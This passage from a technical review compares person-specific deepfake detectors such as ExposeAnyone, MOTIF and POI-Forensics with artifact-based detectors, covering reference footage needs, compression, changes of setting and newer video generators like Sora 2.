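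On the preview of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, this raised the AUC from 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing, to 93.5%. Shiohara and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating shape from expression. They did not test the fixed shape without the further adjustment, so we don't know how much each contributed.

MOTIF gets good results from frame-by-frame estimates, probably because any information about identity helps it, including face shape. ExposeAnyone has to predict expressions from speech, and errors from the shape estimate have little to do with what the person is saying.

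ExposeAnyone may still measure face shape as well as behaviour, even though it fixes the shape. When it checks a questioned video, it uses the face shape of the person of interest, taken from the first reference video. If the face in the questioned video has a different shape, the expression coefficients have to make up the difference. For example, if a performer's mouth is wider than the victim's, the software would record a slight smile in every frame, and the detector could flag the video because of the performer's anatomy. This could easily have happened with the Facebook videos, because they are all face swaps and many still look like the performer.

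ExposeAnyone's high score on KoDF is better evidence that it measures behaviour, because all the fakes in that test are meant to preserve the victim's face. Shiohara and colleagues left out the face swaps because a detector could spot them from irrelevant details such as clothes and background. But if a generator distorted the victim's face, the distortion would also show up as false expressions, because the face shape is held fixed.

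Experiments that animate one face with several people's movements can show how much such distortions matter. In *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, by Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), a network had to tell whether the face in a video was animated by that person's own movements or by somebody else's. Given one still frame, it had an AUC of 61.0%, so distortions and fixed expressions helped only a little. Given only the changes from frame to frame, it reached 87.7%. Movement can identify a person when a network has to rely on it, but MOTIF's results show that a detector can score almost as well without it.

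## How much genuine footage is needed, and from which settings?

A detector can compare a questioned video only with the genuine footage collected of that person. Since 2019, the amount required has fallen from hours to a few minutes per person. The choice of footage now matters more than the amount, because people move differently in a speech than in an interview.

### From hours to minutes

For their 2019 detectors, Agarwal and colleagues had between 2.2 hours (Warren) and 12.5 hours (Obama) of usable footage per politician. More footage did not clearly lead to better results. Warren's detector had the highest average AUC, while Trump's, with 6.1 hours, had the lowest. This comparison is rough because each politician had different impersonators.

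A detector that has learned from thousands of other people needs much less footage of each new person. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues measured how the number of four-second reference clips affects the accuracy of their face-swap detector, which combines Behavior-Net with face recognition. They tested this on the US politicians, the only people for whom they had hours of video.

| Reference clips per person | Total length, at most | Average accuracy |
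|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 seconds | 65.4% |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 92.2% |
| 50 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 93.2% |
| 100 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 97.3% |
| 2,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 97.7% |

Two minutes of footage is enough to reach 92.2% accuracy. Adding two more hours raises accuracy by only 5.5 points, but this removes about two thirds of the remaining errors. The researchers picked clips at random from hours of video, so the 30 clips that make up the two minutes probably came from many different recordings. Two continuous minutes of one speech would contain less variety and might work less well.

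Cozzolino and colleagues tested how much reference footage POI-Forensics needs and whether it should come from more than one video. When all the reference segments came from one video, the AUC never exceeded 84%, however long the video was. With segments from several videos, the AUC reached 92% once there were at least 40 segments, or two minutes in total. They recommend at least ten 30-second videos, which provide 100 segments.

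Varied reference footage helps even a detector that ignores movement. Affatato and colleagues tested CUPID, which compares skin, using one frame from each reference video. Using ten videos instead of one raised the AUC by 11 points on FakeAVCeleb and 7 on DeepSpeak, while taking more frames from each video made almost no difference. The gain was smaller on KoDF, probably because all of a person's videos in that dataset show the same scene.

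Shiohara and colleagues tried even smaller reference sets of 15, 30, 60 and 120 seconds. ExposeAnyone outperformed ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics at every length and improved more with additional footage. POI-Forensics needs at least two videos to measure how much a person normally varies, so it could not run on the 15-second set, which had only one. The longer sets also contained more videos, so it is unclear whether the extra length or the extra videos caused the improvement.

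ExposeAnyone's best-known results also relied on more footage than this. It scored 95.3% on the Korean videos, for which most reference sets had 64 eight-second clips, or about eight and a half minutes. Shiohara and colleagues used another eight genuine videos of each person to set a threshold, but two of their four main test collections had too few videos for that.

Referee, the detector by Boo and colleagues, uses a single short reference clip. Its AUC on FakeAVCeleb was 99.7% whether the clip lasted one second or three. Referee did almost as well on that dataset without the reference speaker's identity information, so the result doesn't show that one second captures a person's mannerisms.

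### The length of the questioned video

A short questioned video is harder to judge. Agarwal and colleagues retrained the 2019 Obama detector for several clip lengths and averaged the AUC over strangers, impersonators and all three types of fake:

| Clip length | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 80% |
| 5 seconds | 91% |
| 10 seconds | 96% |
| 15 seconds | 97% |
| 20 seconds | 98% |

A likely reason is that a correlation is reliable only if it is based on several movements. In two seconds, a speaker may nod once and smile once. If the two happen to coincide, the correlation is high even if the speaker doesn't usually combine them. Over 20 seconds, such coincidences tend to average out. But a brief alteration is also easier to miss in a longer clip.

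### When the setting changes

Agarwal and colleagues trained the Obama detector on his weekly addresses, in which he speaks to the camera from a prepared text. They then tested it on two other groups of genuine videos. In the first group he also spoke to the camera, but on other occasions, such as the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death and a promotional video. The second group was very different from the addresses, and included an interview in which he looked at the interviewer and a live interview in which he often paused and looked down in thought.

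| Genuine videos of Obama | AUC, ten-second clips | AUC, whole segments |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly addresses | 96% | 99% |
| Other videos spoken to the camera | 91% | 98% |
| Interviews | 61% | 66% |
| Interviews, after retraining with interviews | 82% | 87% |

At an AUC of 61%, the detector rates a genuine interview clip as more suspicious than a fake or a clip of someone else in almost four out of ten comparisons. Judging whole segments removed most of the loss for the other videos spoken to the camera, but added only five points for the interviews. Combining many clips reduces random errors, but it does not remove the consistent differences between the interviews and the addresses.

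A detector can flag a genuine video as fake if its reference footage comes only from other settings. Suppose the correlation between a politician's head tilt and smiling averages 0.6 in her speeches, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.2 in her interviews. An interview clip with a correlation of 0.2 is four standard deviations below the speech average, so a detector that has only speeches for comparison will treat it as fake.

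Suppose that half the reference clips come from interviews. The average falls to 0.4 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.22, so the same clip is less than one standard deviation from the average. But an impostor with a correlation of 0.1, who was five standard deviations from the speeches' average, is now only 1.3 from the new one and may pass as genuine. This could be one reason why retraining brought the Obama detector back to only 82%. Even that figure may be too high, because Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test interviews out of the retraining.

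The suggested options are to collect more varied footage or to train a separate model for each setting. Separate models would accept only a narrow range of expressions and movements as genuine, but each needs enough footage of its own, and interviews yield little usable footage for their length. Only 1.5 of 4.1 hours of interview-style video were usable, compared with 1.3 of 1.5 hours of video spoken to the camera.

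MOTIF's adjustment for normal variation has the same limitation. If every reference video shows a speech at a podium, the software cannot estimate how much the person's behavior changes in an interview.

Other results suggest that general detectors can still work despite some changes of setting. ID-Reveal, for example, did well in its main test even though the reference videos always came from different settings than the questioned video. Training may help, because networks that learn to match different videos of the same person must ignore some of what changes between recordings.

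No one has tested the Zelenskyy detector in a comparable way. Boháček and Farid collected 207 minutes of press briefings, 161 minutes of him in an armchair, 91 minutes of public addresses and 47 minutes of him in a bunker. Because they divided the clips at random, all four settings appeared in both training and testing. They could have measured how well the detector works in a new setting by training it on three of the four and testing it on the last.

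### Camera angle and language

Camera angle makes the Obama interviews harder to interpret. Obama may have moved differently in them, but the software also measures action units less reliably when a speaker looks away from the camera, so it may have measured his normal movements incorrectly. Cozzolino and colleagues noticed that POI-Forensics, which does not use action units, also does worse on faces in profile. They think this is because most of its training videos show people from the front.

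Language can matter too. When Shiohara and colleagues trained ExposeAnyone only on VoxCeleb2, which contains little Korean, its AUC on the Korean collection KoDF fell from 95.3% to 87.7%, a drop they attribute to language. The AUC changed by less than one point on their three other main collections, so the smaller amount of training data cannot easily explain the drop. However, withholding the sound from the full model made little difference on KoDF, so the missing training videos probably affected more than how the model interprets Korean speech sounds.

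Boo and colleagues also blame language for the low scores of ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics on KoDF, but the type of fake is a better explanation. Affatato and colleagues report that ID-Reveal's AUC for face swaps was 93.6% on KoDF and 93.9% on DeepSpeak, which is not a Korean collection. For reenactments, it was low on both, at 67.0% and 72.2%. Language could still have a small effect that these figures don't show, since KoDF has only one scene per person, which makes its videos easier to match.

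The reference videos in the KoDF tests are also in Korean, so the tests don't show what happens when a person switches languages. A reference set of Zelenskyy speaking Ukrainian might be a poor match for a speech he gives in English.

### Age, illness, stress and emotion

Psychological studies, including the one by Cohn and colleagues, suggest that people's facial habits are stable for months or years. In *Dynamics of facial expression*, Schmidt and Cohn (2001) analysed 195 spontaneous smiles from 95 people. Differences between people in how strongly they used the main smiling muscle were stable across two sessions a year apart. In *Behavioral stability across time and situations*, Weisbuch, Slepian and colleagues found that medical students' nonverbal behaviour in clinical skills tests was consistent between their first and third years, but their verbal behaviour was not. In a second group,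 nonverbal behaviour was also consistent between a mock interview and an informal conversation.

This is encouraging, but it isn't enough for a detector. Someone may smile more than other people for decades while the way they smile changes with age, and the detector could then reject genuine new videos of them.

None of the detector studies described so far reports testing a video recorded years after the reference set, or one in which the person is ill, exhausted or under stress. An illness that weakens one side of the face would probably change many of the measurements.

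There is slightly more evidence on emotion. Agarwal and colleagues found that Behavior-Net's embeddings of an actor depend on the situation, but the scenes also differed in expression (neutral, angry, happy or laughing), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of emotion from that of the situation.

The lack of tests matters in practice because the videos that most need checking are often unusual. Even in a real video, a president announcing a surrender or speaking from a hospital bed may not move as they do in a weekly address.

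### Choosing and checking reference videos

The most useful reference videos resemble the questioned one. To check a television interview, a user should look for other recent interviews in the same language, filmed from a similar angle. If no such footage exists, a poor match is only weak evidence of a fake.

The footage should also come from several days. Ten clips of one speech share a mood, a room and a camera, so they show little about how much the person normally varies. For their Sora 2 tests, Shiohara and colleagues kept only passages where the person was speaking and software could find the face in every frame. Requiring speech is sensible because ExposeAnyone's scores are less stable when nobody is talking.

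If a user suspects a lip-sync fake and finds the genuine video it was made from, the reference set should not include that video. The unaltered parts of the fake would match it almost perfectly and could raise the fake's score. Comparing the two videos side by side gives better evidence.

Even one fake video in the reference set can seriously impair detection. POI-Forensics and MOTIF both look for the closest match in the set, so one fake could make similar fakes pass as genuine. ExposeAnyone takes the shape of the person's face from the first reference video, so if that video were fake, it would distort the measurements of all the others.

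A user can look for videos that don't belong in the reference set by scoring each one against the rest, as MOTIF does when it calibrates its scores, and investigating any that match poorly. But a lip-sync fake may match well because most of it is genuine, and a poor match may be a real video from an unusual setting, which is worth keeping for the variety it adds. The user therefore has to establish where every video came from.

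Boháček and Farid took their footage from YouTube and the official website of the Ukrainian president's office. An official website is safer than an anonymous upload, but it can still be compromised. Hackers broke into a real television channel's website and posted the surrender video there. Recordings of the same event by two independent broadcasters are harder to fake. Footage from before 2017, when the term "deepfake" first appeared, is very unlikely to be a deepfake, but it shows the person at a younger age.

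## Is it more reliable than looking for traces of synthesis?

A person-specific detector is worth the effort of collecting a reference set only if it catches fakes that an artifact-based detector would miss. On clean video, the best artifact-based detectors do about as well as person-specific ones overall, and better on lip-sync fakes. After heavy compression, person-specific detectors do much better on fakes that change the whole face, but they are still weak on lip-sync fakes.

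### How artifact-based detectors learn

Most artifact-based detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples to give genuine and fake faces clearly different scores. They can detect traces too faint for a person to see, but some of these traces are specific to the generators in the training data. Many published detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset, and a newer generator may leave different traces.

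Some researchers make imitation fakes for training instead. To train SBI, for example, they slightly alter a copy of a photograph and blend its face back into the original. The network learns to spot blending seams in general, but this doesn't help with fakes that have no seam.

Compression also makes traces of synthesis harder to detect. When a website re-encodes a video, the software splits each picture into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones only roughly or not at all. Many traces of synthesis are fine patterns, so strong compression erases them. It also adds blur and blockiness, which can cause errors in a network trained on little compressed video.

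### An early comparison on Obama

In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues compared their Obama detector with XceptionNet, an image recognition network that the FaceForensics++ team had trained to detect three kinds of face manipulation. They saved the videos in the common H.264 format at quality setting 20, then recompressed them at setting 40, which means stronger compression. The table gives the AUC.

| Fakes of Obama | XceptionNet, setting 20 | XceptionNet, setting 40 | Movement correlations, setting 20 | Movement correlations, setting 40 |
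|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | 84% | 71% | 93% | 93% |
| Reenactments | 53% | 76% | 98% | 96% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 50% | 50% | 95% | 92% |

XceptionNet worked reasonably well on face swaps until the researchers compressed them. It did no better than guessing on lip-sync fakes, a type it had not seen in training. It did better on reenactments after compression, which is odd for a detector that relies on fine traces, but the test had only 20 reenactment segments.

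The comparison favours the person-specific detector in two ways. XceptionNet classified single frames, while the correlations covered ten seconds of video. Agarwal and colleagues also used the version with 29 correlations, which they had selected using some of the fakes.

### MOTIF and LipForensics

In 2026, Affatato and colleagues compared MOTIF with four artifact-based detectors and two older person-specific ones. They tested them all on the original files of four deepfake collections and on copies recompressed at setting 40 to imitate what video platforms do.

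| Detector | Family | Mean AUC, original | Mean AUC, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | Artifact-based | 95.2% | 70.4% |
| RealForensics | Artifact-based | 91.4% | 69.6% |
| FTCN | Artifact-based | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Winner of Facebook's challenge | Artifact-based | 85.0% | 61.7% |
| MOTIF | Person-specific | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| ID-Reveal | Person-specific | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| POI-Forensics, without sound | Person-specific | 75.7% | 74.6% |

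ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics did worse than all four artifact-based detectors on the original files but better than all four on the compressed copies. The ranking reversed because the artifact-based detectors lost 24.6 points on average, while the scores of ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics hardly changed.

LipForensics, the best detector on clean video, starts from a network trained to lip-read, then learns from fakes which mouth movements look wrong. The next table compares LipForensics with MOTIF by type of fake.

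| Type of fake and collection | LipForensics, original | MOTIF, original | LipForensics, compressed | MOTIF, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps, DF-TIMIT | 97.9% | 100.0% | 73.3% | 100.0% |
| Face swaps, FakeAVCeleb | 96.5% | 90.8% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Face swaps, DeepSpeak | 84.1% | 99.4% | 60.8% | 98.8% |
| Face swaps, KoDF | 88.7% | 96.9% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Face swaps with lip-sync, FakeAVCeleb | 96.1% | 92.8% | 59.0% | 88.9% |
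| Reenactments, DeepSpeak | 93.7% | 88.0% | 48.1% | 76.5% |
| Reenactments, KoDF | 91.2% | 89.7% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Lip-sync fakes, FakeAVCeleb | 95.7% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Lip-sync fakes, DeepSpeak | 97.8% | 87.3% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| Lip-sync fakes, KoDF | 99.6% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 94.9% |

MOTIF is better on face swaps in three of the four collections, even without compression, but LipForensics is better on all the uncompressed reenactments and lip-sync fakes. LipForensics's overall lead comes from FakeAVCeleb, where it beats MOTIF by 32 points on lip-sync fakes. Without that collection, the two detectors have almost identical mean AUCs on clean video (94.9% and 94.7%).

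Even after compression, MOTIF is not the better choice for lip-sync fakes. LipForensics stays slightly ahead of MOTIF on two of the three collections, and both score close to chance on the third. On DeepSpeak's compressed lip-sync fakes, RealForensics reaches 83.5%, 12 points more than MOTIF. MOTIF's large advantage after compression therefore comes from face swaps and from DeepSpeak's reenactments.

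CUPID, which compares skin instead of movement, shows a similar overall pattern. Affatato and colleagues left lip-sync fakes out of that test, but LipForensics still led on clean video, 94.6% to CUPID's 89.3%. After compression, CUPID reached 86.1%, while the best artifact-based detector reached 70.9%. These figures are averages of AUCs calculated separately for each person, which can hide differences between people's typical scores. When the researchers ranked everyone's videos together, all the figures fell slightly, but CUPID still trailed on clean video and led after compression.

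### ExposeAnyone and newer detectors

In January 2026, Shiohara and colleagues compared ExposeAnyone with 20 other detectors, including several artifact-based ones from 2025. The table shows the AUC for ExposeAnyone and four of the strongest other detectors.

| Detector | DF-TIMIT | Preview of Facebook's challenge | KoDF | IDForge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExposeAnyone | 99.7% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
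| DFD-FCG (2025) | 99.0% | 90.0% | 97.4% | 77.6% | 91.0% |
| AltFreezing (2023) | 99.8% | 69.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| ForensicsAdapter (2025) | 97.3% | 94.0% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| LipForensics (2021) | 96.7% | 69.9% | 96.0% | 93.1% | 88.9% |

ExposeAnyone does not come first on any of the four collections, but it has the best average because it has no bad result, while each of the others falls below 85% at least once. This consistency is useful because a user rarely knows which generator made a suspect video, and so cannot pick the artifact-based detector that would handle it best.

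The paper does not separate the results by type of fake, but the contents of the collections give some indication. DF-TIMIT and the Facebook preview contain face swaps. The KoDF test contains only audio-driven fakes and reenactments, and three artifact-based detectors in the table beat ExposeAnyone on it. This agrees with MOTIF's results on clean video, where LipForensics did best on fakes that keep the victim's own face.

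Shiohara and colleagues also degraded the IDForge videos in seven ways, including blur, noise and compression, each at five levels of severity. LipForensics and AltFreezing did slightly better than ExposeAnyone on the untouched videos, but on average they fell behind at even the mildest level of degradation. Severe video compression lowered ExposeAnyone's score by 2.0 points, to about 90%, and AltFreezing's by 36.7 points, to about 59%. The researchers left DFD-FCG, the best supervised rival, out of this test because of its low score on IDForge, so it is unknown how well it withstands compression.

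### How fair are these comparisons?

In both benchmarks, the person-specific detectors used genuine footage of each person and the other detectors did not. This is a reasonable comparison for choosing a detector when such footage exists. It doesn't prove that movement is a better clue than traces of synthesis, because an artifact-based detector might also improve with the footage.

The footage could be used to set a threshold for each person. Shiohara and colleagues did this for ExposeAnyone on KoDF but left DFD-FCG at its standard threshold. ExposeAnyone classified between 86.4% and 90.9% of videos correctly, depending on how strict the threshold was. DFD-FCG classified 86.6% correctly, despite its higher AUC. Setting a threshold for each person with DFD-FCG too might have narrowed or closed that gap.

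The artifact-based detectors had a different advantage, since most of them had trained on fakes, unlike MOTIF and ExposeAnyone.

The artifact-based detectors compared with MOTIF are also old, dating from 2020 to 2022. Newer ones do well on collections they were not trained on. The detector in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) averages 94.5% on five such collections, and the one in *Spatiotemporal Message Flow Adapter for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) averages 92.8%. The second detector needs no reference footage and reaches 93.3% on the preview of Facebook's challenge, practically the same as ExposeAnyone. The two tests may have used different videos, though, because Shiohara and colleagues selected only part of the collection.

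A high average score can also hide poor results. *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection with Semantic Fine-grained Alignment* (2026) reports that ForensicsAdapter averaged 90.5% within datasets but fell to 66.5% in the worst comparison across datasets.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same detector and collection. Affatato and colleagues measured 97.6% for ID-Reveal on DF-TIMIT, while Shiohara and colleagues measured 60.4%. For RealForensics on KoDF, they measured 93.1% and 72.6% respectively. The choice of fakes cannot explain the second gap, because Shiohara and colleagues left out KoDF's face swaps. RealForensics scored lowest on those fakes in the other paper, so leaving them out should have raised its score.

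Such gaps probably come from how each group selected, cut and processed the videos. ExposeAnyone's average of 95.2% therefore does not show that it is better than MOTIF, which scored 90.8%. Affatato and colleagues did not include ExposeAnyone in their comparison.

### Fakes from social media

Artifact-based detectors do much worse on fakes that have circulated online than on research collections. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and 173 political videos that people had shared on social media since 2018. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of only 73.7% on video. Paid commercial tools generally did better than free ones. Most of the videos were below 720p, and many had probably been edited and compressed several times.

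Other tests had similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a benchmark of fakes shared in 2024, on which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on generated footage of crises, not specifically of faces. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they caught fewer than 8% of the fakes on average, hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

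Compression is only one reason detectors are less accurate on social media videos. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a detector called LAA-Net was 99% accurate on a standard benchmark but 69% accurate on videos from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. When they added typical social media effects to research videos, the accuracy of an XceptionNet detector trained on FaceForensics++ fell from 80.3% to 62.4% with subtitles and to 48.7% with viewers' comments scrolling across the picture.

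Beauty filters increased both kinds of error in another detector. Heavy skin smoothing raised its false alarm rate from 27.1% to 39.3%, and heavy face brightening raised the share of fakes it missed from 21.7% to 35.0%. Training on videos with overlays improved accuracy on real social media videos by about five points.

None of the eight detectors that Yang and colleagues tested is person-specific. The tests of person-specific detectors described so far used fakes that researchers had made or commissioned, apart from a few taken from the web. Person-specific detectors withstand compression, but overlays and filters could still cause errors. Subtitles can cover the mouth, and a filter that slims the face or enlarges the eyes changes the shape that MOTIF measures. MOTIF might therefore classify a genuine video of a politician with such a filter as fake.

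### Unnatural faces without a reference set

Some detectors analyse faces and their movements without reference footage of the person. They check whether a face behaves like a human face in general.

Norman and Farid use face recognition software to compute how similar the face is in every pair of frames. A video of 5,000 frames, just under three minutes, has about 12.5 million pairs. In the genuine videos they show, the similarities cluster around 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and few are below 0.8. Some face swaps have a second cluster between 0.7 and 0.8, perhaps because the software worked poorly on certain poses or expressions. The detector summarises the distribution in nine numbers, such as its average and spread, and a set of decision trees uses them to classify the video.

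Its accuracy was 96.6% on face swaps from the program it had trained on, but between 82% and 86% when the researchers trained it on one version of the program and tested it on a sufficiently different one. It correctly classified nine out of ten videos in a small set from YouTube. Reducing the resolution to a quarter lowered its accuracy only to 93.1%, but reducing the bitrate (the amount of data per second) by a quarter lowered it to 71.6%. On Celeb-DF, a collection it had not trained on, its accuracy was 48.3%.

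Retraining brought these figures back up to 94.9% for videos at mixed bitrates and 99.1% for Celeb-DF, so the clues were still present, but the values that separated genuine videos from fakes had changed. Although this detector measures faces, it has the same difficulty with new conditions as other detectors trained on fakes. It also works best on videos at least a minute long, but 74.6% of the political videos Lin and colleagues collected were shorter.

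Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, looked for unnatural movement instead. They used software to group action units that tend to occur together, such as raised cheeks and lip corners in a smile. They picked one to represent each of three groups and measured how smoothly and regularly it changed over time. Their best detector had an AUC of 69.4% on 94 videos from DFD, the collection of paid actors.

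ID-Reveal reached 96% on face swaps from the same collection. The reference set is probably one reason for the difference, but ID-Reveal is also a larger network that measures the shape of the face, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference set.

Murphy and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 76.5% on emotional videos and 60.5% on unemotional ones, where it wrongly flagged 72% of genuine videos as fake. The difference in AUC was not statistically significant, but a second experiment suggests a reason for it. The researchers trained a program on genuine videos to recognise positive, neutral and negative expressions. It recognised half of the negative expressions in new genuine videos but only a quarter of those in face swaps, so swapping the face seems to weaken the movements that convey emotion.

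SpeechForensics, another detector that needs no reference set or fakes for training, checks whether the lip movements match the voice. In Shiohara and colleagues' comparison, it scored 93.7% on IDForge, slightly more than ExposeAnyone, but only 63.6% on the preview of Facebook's challenge.

### Choosing and combining detectors

Without genuine footage of the person, the only options are an artifact-based detector or a check for unnatural faces. Artifact-based detectors are also better suited to screening large numbers of videos. ForensicsAdapter takes 0.37 seconds to process an eight-second video, while ExposeAnyone takes about 46 seconds.

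For a suspected lip-sync fake, a detector that specialises in mouth movements is the better first choice, preferably run on the original file. For a face swap of a well-known person in a heavily compressed video, or for a suspected human impersonator, a person-specific detector is better.

Using both kinds of detector could help because they fail on different fakes. LipForensics performed poorly on DeepSpeak's face swaps, which MOTIF detected almost perfectly, and MOTIF performed poorly on FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync fakes, which LipForensics detected well. Neither benchmark tested such a combination. The closest evidence is from *Lightweight Complementary-Cue Fusion for Robust Video Face Forgery Detection* (2026), which combines several kinds of artifact. Its best combination had an average AUC of 75.0% on eight collections, compared with 73.0% for the best detector that did not combine them.

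The benefit depends on how a user combines the results. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of genuine videos, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Fakes caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 10% |
| Flag if either detector flags | 96% | 19% |
| Flag only if both detectors flag | 64% | 1% |

Flagging a video when either detector flags it makes sense if a person will check every flagged video. Requiring both detectors to agree is safer when a false accusation would do serious harm. In practice, their errors will not be fully independent, since a blurred or partly hidden face can mislead both.

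Averaging the two scores can make the result worse if one detector has little usable evidence. A user should therefore give the artifact-based score less weight if the video is heavily compressed, and the person-specific score less weight if the reference set has no footage from a similar setting.

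## Does it still work as generators improve?

Generators that produce cleaner images leave fewer clues for artifact-based detectors, but the person in the video may still move like somebody else, which a person-specific detector can measure. Only generators that learn how a particular person speaks threaten the idea behind person-specific detection, because they remove that mismatch. A small test on OpenAI's Sora 2 suggests that some person-specific detectors still work on cleaner images. There is much less evidence about generators that copy mannerisms.

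### Blinking and hands

In 2018, missing blinks revealed face swaps, but this clue soon stopped being useful because developers could add blinking without knowing anything about the victim. Mannerisms should remain useful for longer, since a generator can learn them only from footage of the person it imitates.

In June 2022, Boháček and Farid predicted that facial and arm movements together would "prove reliable for at least a few years", partly because realistic hands were hard to synthesise. Hands are now much easier to synthesise. HeyGen, a company that sells talking avatars of real people, advertises that avatars made with its Avatar 6 model can point and count to match a script.

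But the Zelenskyy detector measures patterns such as how the height of his right elbow changes as his head tilts, not whether his hands look real. An avatar could gesture convincingly and still get these patterns wrong, so the forecast may hold even though one of the reasons for it has weakened. The original test can't show whether it does, because all of its fakes date from 2022.

### The Sora 2 test

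Shiohara and colleagues tested ExposeAnyone on Sora 2 videos of the YouTuber iJustine, the businessman Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their choice of people was limited because Sora 2 could show only people who had made their likeness available to other users.

The researchers collected eight genuine videos of each person, four for the reference set and four for testing. They cut the reference videos into 40 eight-second clips and the test videos into 12. To make the fakes, they used AI models to describe the scene and transcribe the speech in the genuine videos, then gave both texts to Sora 2. The scenes in each person's 12 fakes therefore resemble those in the genuine clips, and the words are almost the same, so a detector could not succeed just by picking up on an unusual topic.

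The table gives the AUC for ExposeAnyone and six other detectors.

| Detector | Type | iJustine | Cuban | Altman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExposeAnyone | Person-specific | 98.6% | 84.7% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| ID-Reveal | Person-specific | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.7% | 81.0% |
| POI-Forensics | Person-specific | 41.7% | 43.8% | 72.2% | 52.6% |
| B-Free | Detector of AI-generated images | 66.0% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.3% |
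| EFFORT | Artifact-based | 85.4% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| DFD-FCG | Artifact-based | 36.1% | 53.5% | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| AVAD | Checks whether sound and picture fit | 9.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

DFD-FCG averaged 91.0% on older collections but did no better than guessing on Sora 2 videos. AVAD did far worse than guessing, and for Cuban it rated every fake as more genuine than every real clip. Sora 2 generates speech and video together, so perhaps the two match more consistently than in a real recording.

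Having a reference set did not guarantee success, since POI-Forensics was also close to guessing. ID-Reveal, which dates from 2020, did better than any artifact-based detector and beat ExposeAnyone on Cuban's videos. Shiohara and colleagues give its results only in their supplement, so their main comparison makes ExposeAnyone's lead look larger than it was. (ID-Reveal's three scores actually average 82.2%, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.)

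The test is too small to support firm conclusions. Each person's AUC is based on 12 genuine and 12 fake clips, which form 144 pairs, so moving a single clip from one end of the ranking to the other changes it by 8.3 points. The 12 genuine clips come from only four videos, so they are not independent. Three people are too few to show how often the detector would work for others. If it worked for only half of all people, it would still have a one in eight chance of working for all three.

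The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where one of the researchers works, announced that the detector had correctly identified almost 95% of the manipulated videos, but that figure is the AUC, not the share of fakes caught.

Each user gave Sora 2 only one short recording of themselves, so the model also had little opportunity to learn their mannerisms. The test therefore mainly measures how well detectors work on cleaner images.

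### What has replaced Sora 2

OpenAI ended both the Sora model and the app in April 2026 to save computing power, while Google and xAI continued with theirs, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (October 2026).

Google now offers a close equivalent. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* explains that users record their face and voice, appear in videos made with the Gemini Omni model, and can share the avatar with others. *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (Sharma, 2026) reports that users slowly turn their head and read out random numbers during the recording. In November, Google made avatars in its video editor, Vids, free to create from only a selfie and a voice recording (Google, 2026). *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google restricts the Vids avatars to the account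 holder's own likeness to prevent misuse.

A selfie contains no movement, so the generator has to base the avatar's movements on how people move in general. Reading out numbers also reveals little about how someone talks in an interview. Person-specific detectors should therefore do well on these avatars, but the studies described so far did not test this. Affatato and colleagues published CUPID and MOTIF after Google introduced Gemini Omni, but tested both on older collections.

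### Generators that copy a person's way of speaking

Most talking-face generators are not designed to copy mannerisms. They learn from many speakers how a face usually moves with speech, which averages out individual habits, as Lu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *MirrorTalk* (2026). Their own generator computes an embedding of a person's speaking style from a short reference video, using the expression coefficients of a 3D morphable model. A diffusion model then produces expressions for new speech, relying more on the style embedding for the upper face and more on the sound for the lower face.

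The table shows a score for similarity of speaking style, on two collections of talking faces. Higher means closer to the person's own style.

| Video | CREMA-D | HDTF |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| MirrorTalk | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| EchoMimic, the best of six older generators | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Wav2Lip | 0.826 | 0.841 |

MirrorTalk closes about nine tenths of the gap between EchoMimic and genuine video, but Lu and colleagues give no score for genuine video of a different person. If different people with similar styles typically scored 0.93, MirrorTalk's 0.937 on CREMA-D would be much less impressive.

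*Talk Like You* (2026) describes a system that learns a person's lip habits from four seconds of reference video, such as how far they open their mouth for "bus", widen it for "leave" and purse their lips for "food". It can also apply these habits to the mouth in an existing video. This could weaken the word-based detector that Agarwal and colleagues built in 2021, which looks for such habits. In a small study, more than 20 people rated the system's imitation of the reference speaker's habits 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 and 1.5 for two earlier systems.

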